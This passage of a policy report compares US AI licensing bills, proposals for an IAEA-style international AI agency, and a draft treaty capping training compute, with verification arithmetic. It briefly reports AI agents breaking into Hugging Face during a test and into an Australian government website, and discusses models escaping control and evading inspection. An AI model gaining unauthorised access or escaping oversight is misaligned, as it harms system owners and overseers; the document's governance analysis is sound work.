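| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary, in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government, if a model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, by withholding approval |
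| What standard applies | The developer's own plan for severe risks | No binding federal safety standard | Safety standards that the government sets | Approval before release |
| Whether state law survives | Not on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting; rules protecting minors survive | Yes, if it is more protective | Yes, if it is stronger | Yes, if it is stronger |
| Status | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Summary; no bill text had followed by 26 November | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |

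The most important difference between FRONTIER and MONITOR is what happens if the government does nothing. Under FRONTIER, a developer can release its model unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the developer's work, with civil or criminal penalties if it refused to comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under MONITOR, which is a full licensing system, the model stays unreleased until somebody approves it. An overworked or timid regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under FRONTIER and hold up safe ones under MONITOR.

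SAFE is harder to classify. A model would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test it before internal use as well as before release, so the draft would also cover models that a company never sells. It would also limit the pace of development, and it includes a liability title. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues complain mainly about the draft's timetable, under which the Secretary could issue these orders almost immediately but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

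Whether the government or private organisations should do the testing is disputed. Private organisations can grow with demand and need fewer public employees, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has his own bill, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a similar plan, argues that with only about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry that does not exist yet. The institute also warns that the strength of a pre-release testing requirement is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up. Given the state of the Commerce Department's testing division in November, SAFE would need considerable money and staff before its evaluators could do the job.

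The other dispute was over state law, and the bills' approach to it changed considerably in four months. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". That is a reasonable concern for a company that would otherwise have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's parent draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so many state laws. On 16 September a coalition of civil-society groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they also asked for mandatory independent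 audits and binding standards set by the government, not the companies.

Trahan's revision would give them the minimum, but not binding federal standards. It would also add a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision may have lost her a Republican partner, since Obernolte was still talking to her in early December but had not joined the new version. This left SAFE, which had Maloy's support, as the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

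None of them was close to passing. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September discussing a separate bill that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions and let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters considered even an agreed text unlikely to become law, because Trump's remarks suggested that he would not sign new rules. The Democrats' incoming majorities, which Lau and colleagues put at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, are short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

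### Other proposals for control

Some members of Congress want the government to be able to shut down a model after its release. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. An operator that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

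Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered the breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced it. In July, OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill's definitions cover systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends.

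The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is a sensible way to prevent indefinite delays, although it also benefits developers whose models are too complicated to review in time.

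Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, the framework she released on 1 October, would license AI companies as well as their models. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would have to be renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define an AI company. Many businesses worth over $1 billion build some AI, so the definition would greatly affect how many need Congress's approval. Congress would also have to settle disputes about market power and labour along with the one about safety, which makes the plan considerably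 harder to pass.

Anthropic proposed much narrower powers. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

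Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The threat would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would override some state laws on audits and incident reporting. The law firm notes that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed came close to those thresholds, although the test concerns what a model might do in the future.

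Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and says it arguably makes stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The events of June support the second point, since Lutnick needed only a letter then but would apparently have needed a judge under Anthropic's draft. Whether that is a defect depends on one's view of the June letter. A judge and a written threshold would provide the appeal and published criteria that the administration's critics found missing. But the threshold is so high that officials might have to allow the release of a seriously dangerous model because they could not prove the danger was imminent. Anthropic also had an interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it. A company spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that Anthropic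 had advocated since June.

Amodei's outline of 30 November seems to go further, since it would let the government block unsafe models. He also called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies, according to Common Dreams, and for safety thresholds that developers would have to meet before advancing their models.

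## An international AI agency on the model of the IAEA

An American licensing law could keep a dangerous foreign model off the American market, but it could not stop a foreign company from training one. Some of the people who wanted national licences in 2023 therefore also wanted an international agency, which they usually compared to the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it opened in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and keep it from being used for military purposes. Governments have not created an AI equivalent. They set up a scientific panel and a regular discussion at the United Nations instead, although more than 30 of them have now said they want to explore something stronger.

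### How nuclear safeguards work, and what an AI agency would count

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to try to establish that a country is not moving nuclear material from power stations and research reactors into weapons. The government first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, then reports later changes. An AI agency could ask for a similar list of advanced chips, the data centres that house them, the largest training runs and perhaps the resulting models. Part of that list would be fairly easy to check, because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

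Inspectors then account for the material, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. They compare that figure with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. But a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

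The nearest AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be an amount of computing power. To rule out a secret training run of 10^26 operations within a year, an inspector would have to notice about 3,200 missing Nvidia H100 chips if they ran at full speed. Chips run slower than that in training, so the number is higher in practice. Finding thousands of missing chips is arguably easier than finding 8 kg of missing plutonium. But an AI agency would have to keep lowering its significant quantity as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics.

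| What the agency would check | What it could measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, location and owner, compared with manufacturers' sales records | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Data centres | Size, power use and cooling | Whether a site is training a frontier model or running ordinary cloud services |
| Training runs | Total operations, estimated from the number of chips, the time and the operator's logs | Runs split between sites, or falsified logs |
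| Model weights | Whether a declared file has changed | Copies of the file |

Model weights are the hardest to account for. The equation above works because removing plutonium from a plant leaves less of it there. A model can be stolen by copying a file, which leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. An agency could therefore apply something like nuclear accounting to the equipment used for training, but not to the finished model.

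When a country's figures do not add up, the inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who can take the matter to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 governments with no vetoes, can ask the country for an explanation and vote to find it in breach of its obligations. An AI board could follow the same procedure, but it would need to agree on what counts as a breach. Missing plutonium is always a problem, whereas an undeclared training run might produce a harmless model, and the tests that could show whether it is harmless are in dispute.

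The IAEA's Board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The United States and China, where companies develop most frontier models, are both permanent members, so either could block action against itself. The nuclear system partly avoids this difficulty because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency that exempted these countries would leave most frontier models uninspected.

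### Three designs from 2023

OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence in May 2023, the month of Altman's first Senate testimony. The agency would "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", as quoted by the Hudson Institute, and could restrict a system's deployment. TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation* adds that it could track the use of computing power. These powers would have made it considerably more powerful than the IAEA, which leaves national regulators to license power stations and decide when they may open.

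The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also supported the idea, according to TRT World. But Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* describes Sunak's proposal as a counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Leaders who endorsed "a global AI agency" therefore did not necessarily want the same kind of institution, since CERN does research and the IAEA checks compliance.

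*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compares four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for safety research, on the model of CERN. Only the governance organisation resembles the IAEA in its inspection role. The comparison is weak evidence that Ho and colleagues wanted any one of these institutions.

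In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met an international standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

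This design has two advantages over OpenAI's. International inspectors would not need routine access to a company's weights and trade secrets, because the national regulator would do the detailed work. Countries could also enforce the standard through trade, without a vote in the Security Council. But exclusion only hurts a country that needs the others' markets or chips. If the United States declined to seek certification, the remaining countries would have to give up American AI, and the chips American companies design, to carry out the threat of exclusion.

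### Objections and replies

The best-known technical objection came from Afina and Lewis (2023), writing for Chatham House, a London think tank. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, they point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with many uses, which they consider difficult or even impossible to contain, especially as more developers publish their models. They also acknowledge that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Their argument is strong against a plan to control finished models but weaker against a plan to oversee the largest training runs, because an agency could monitor the supercomputers, at least while those runs remain expensive.

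Afina and Lewis preferred an international body like the IPCC, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its rules. They also suggested releasing AI products in stages under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. This resembles the national licensing that Congress never enacted, so alternatives to the nuclear model are not necessarily easier to adopt.

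Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, raised a political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). States agreed to nuclear safeguards because they agreed about the danger, but Stewart argued that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world. Nabil adds that China, Russia and the United States all regard nuclear proliferation as generally harmful, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. He notes that in 2023 five countries, including India and Russia, voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

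The evidence has changed since then. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At that month's UN meetings, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to a UN envoy's count reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Incidents like the Australian one make loss of control less hypothetical for governments, though they do not show that AI could destroy the world. Stewart's condition is still unmet where it matters most, in the United States, whose government does not accept that the danger calls for a global regulator.

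Nabil's own main objection is that one agency could not sensibly handle autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development together. He would have existing UN bodies handle AI within their own fields. This objection applies to a general-purpose agency, but OpenAI had asked for one with a much narrower scope. He also notes that the IAEA monitors governments and nuclear plants, whereas private companies lead AI development. Trager's proposal partly addresses this by making each government accountable for the companies on its territory.

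Responding to a violation is a separate problem from detecting one. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines one nuclear case and two involving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure to the IAEA.

The IAEA did its job in Iran. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, it investigated, found Iran in violation of the NPT and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 after a change of president. The deal was still in place in weakened form when Wasil wrote, but UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.

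The OPCW can inspect a suspected site at as little as 12 hours' notice, but like the IAEA, it relies on the UN Security Council for serious penalties. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges after finding that Syria had violated the chemical weapons ban. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council imposed nothing stricter. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW did not officially investigate.

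Wasil thinks an AI agency could still be useful because trusted inspectors give governments valuable information. He also thinks even a temporary agreement can succeed if it gives researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model for AI, but they call the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit the agency with helping to change countries' behaviour in nearly every other case of non-compliance except North Korea's.

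The slow process is a greater worry for AI than for nuclear weapons. More than a decade passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and the deal, and an AI company could release many generations of models in that time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, makes a similar complaint about negotiating an agency. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. A former OECD official argues, however, in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can create institutions quickly in a crisis. Her examples include the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded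 in 1989 to combat money laundering, but neither had to inspect technology that its most powerful members considered a military advantage.

### What governments created instead

Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), considered an international agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. It said states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and measures to help poorer countries.

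The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). They assess existing research and publish an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. They cannot demand a model from a company or inspect a data centre. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026 and a shorter brief on loss of human control in September.

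The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. It has widened participation; Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first session had never taken part in an AI debate before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"*. The Dialogue can produce a summary but no binding decisions, and neither it nor the panel covers military AI. Together, the panel and the Dialogue resemble Ho's Commission on Frontier AI with the addition of a forum. They substitute for the agency by responding to the demand for international oversight, but they have no power to inspect anyone.

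National AI institutes have come closer to inspection. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya but not China, formed an international network of these institutes to share testing methods and run joint exercises. The network has no authority over developers, and the British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 UN members should not get the same assurance. He wants international technical staff to work directly with the laboratories, as IAEA inspectors work inside nuclear facilities, and thinks companies would cooperate because testing gives them a credential. But a company that cooperates for a credential can stop when the results are embarrassing, whereas countries under IAEA safeguards have a treaty obligation.

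China has meanwhile promoted its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. A second international body without the United States could make a universal agency harder to negotiate, since countries may have to choose which one to strengthen.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that could most easily block an agency, agreed on a much smaller arrangement in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November. The dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits, and a separate channel would let each government alert the other to serious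 AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would share.

These details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need a domestic system for making large AI companies report incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts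 down a hospital. With that focus, the governments might never discuss a break-in that did little damage, even if it was a useful warning.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is a form of crisis communication, and neither government has agreed to let the other check what its companies are training. It could still help a future agency if officials agree on what counts as a serious incident, which is one of the definitions inspectors would need.

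### Government support for an agency in 2026

The strongest government backing for an agency came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement with 22 first signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, South Africa and the European Commission. The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). Guterres supported the idea the same day. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had backed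 the call.

The signatories committed to less than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. They asked for exploration, not negotiations, and as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, they did not define the thresholds or create a testing regime. The first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, four of the five countries that can veto a Security Council decision.

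Two days later the Security Council heard from the companies. Amodei asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international incident reporting. France wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and more cooperation across borders. The United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that it should share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. The US position is compatible with the network of institutes and the dialogue with China, but not with an inspectorate.

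In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower job. It would oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Developers would initially keep such models disconnected from outside networks. An inspector could check whether a model was disconnected more easily than whether it was safe in general, but only at sites the inspector knew about.

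On 23 November Guterres and Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed a summit in Bridgetown by calling for a multilateral framework on AI risks. Guterres wanted states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. The summit produced no agreement between states, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments.

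President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a way to apply pressure without the Security Council. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued in a video message to the summit that companies should gain access to markets only if they accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. This resembles the trade enforcement in Trager's design, but without a certifying organisation. By 4 December the call for an agency had got as far as a political statement, and no government appeared to have put a draft charter before the UN. Guterres, its most prominent supporter there, was due to leave office at the end of the month.

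## A treaty capping compute and halting superintelligence

An agency modelled on the IAEA would need a rule to enforce, and most of its supporters have left it to governments to write one. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, has drafted a very strict one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which no country could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. No government has adopted the draft, but Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose related bans in the United States.

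### What the treaty would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty would presume that any unauthorised training above its compute limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the limits matter much more than the definition. There are three of them:

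- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. This would limit improvements to models that people have already downloaded.
- Training runs above 10^22 operations would need advance approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither.

The cap on new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the figure in most American bills. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low to leave room for algorithmic progress and because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also point out that earlier arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. The Washington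 Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would give a technical body its training code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

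The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council in charge of the treaty. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but the council would decide whether to adopt them.

### Tracking chips and restricting research

To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents of chips unregistered, an amount that would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to register every larger cluster and put it in a facility that inspectors could visit. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before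 moving any chips. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

New chips are fairly easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

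Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing, since the treaty would let people keep running existing models. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could permit only slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

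The draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. A fixed compute cap alone would gradually stop working, because algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate the paper cites. Researchers could continue to develop AI for particular uses such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

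### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the cap

The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that they achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues put it at 50 per cent. Their results imply that each H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. This is twice their figure for 16-bit calculations, because they assume the developer uses less precise 8-bit numbers.

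The largest cluster that could stay unregistered would therefore perform 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations a second. It would reach 10^22 operations in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, so its owner could easily carry out a run without the required approval. Reaching the cap on new models, 10^24 operations, would take two years.

The limit on improving existing models is weaker. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, so someone could download a powerful model and illegally improve it in that time. The paper's justification for the 16-chip limit is that training a forbidden new model would take two years, which does not address improvements to an existing one.

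If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a model that used to take 10^24 operations would take 10^23, and the 16 chips could train it in 73 days. To restore the two-year delay, the treaty would have to reduce the unregistered limit to 1.6 chips. Approved training would also become more dangerous, because a run just under the cap could produce a model that once needed 10^25 operations, about two and a half times the compute of DeepSeek-R1. If efficiency continued to triple each year, a tenfold gain would take just over two years.

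The table applies the formula to other cluster sizes and adds the paper's timetable for finding them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time for an equally capable model after a tenfold gain | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 days | Day 100 |
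| 16 | 2 years | 73 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 3.2 years | Never |

With 2025 algorithms, the authorities would find most clusters about when their owners could finish a forbidden training run. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, owners of 100 chips could finish months before anyone found them. The treaty also allows only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but by the paper's estimate, finding the smallest ones would take two years.

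### Violations and withdrawal

Each country would use its own intelligence services to look for violations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. An AI agency would have a similar problem with the Security Council. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by having both countries run independent verification programmes with full access to the technical body's information.

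A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

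A country could legally leave the treaty by giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Members could still attack it later if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that deterring withdrawal is difficult, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

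### Would it work, and what would it cost?

Governments would find secret research harder to detect than secret data centres, since developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reply that relatively few people can do this research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps several hundred are critical to frontier models. Most researchers would prefer a legal job, and governments could interview them, track where they work and put American and Chinese auditors in the riskiest organisations.

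These measures would probably expose a large project, but the paper concedes that a small group might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. A single discovery could seriously weaken the treaty. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the two years in the calculation above to about 100 days.

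AI models might also do the research themselves. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these could contribute much to building superintelligence. By September 2026, the sponsors of the American bill were claiming, in a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI could already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, inspectors would have to look for new training and also monitor what existing models were working on. The paper warns that this might become impossible as models improve.

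Enforcing the treaty against a nuclear power is an even more serious problem. The precedents for Protective Actions include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate would be a weak safeguard.

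Scher and colleagues argue that world leaders would accept limited military action once they understood the danger, and that openly threatening it would make it a better deterrent. They also suggest milder methods that the draft leaves out. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. These threats are more believable than airstrikes on a nuclear power, but a country would have to give its main rival control over infrastructure that much of its economy might depend on.

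The treaty would also sacrifice many of the benefits of better AI, though people could still use existing models and develop specialised ones. The paper acknowledges this, along with costs to industry and the loss of America's technological lead. It argues that these sacrifices are justified because many experts see roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. But in the 2023 survey it cites, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance lower. Still, even a 2 per cent chance of extinction could justify very large sacrifices if the treaty would remove most of the risk.

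It is less certain that the halt needs to last decades. Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems capable of solving it may be too dangerous to trust. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that allows a long halt in case a short one is not enough.

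The final objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would watch researchers, inspect private data centres and gather computing power into fewer places, all of which would help an authoritarian state. The paper replies that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. It suggests keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control between countries and requiring transparency.

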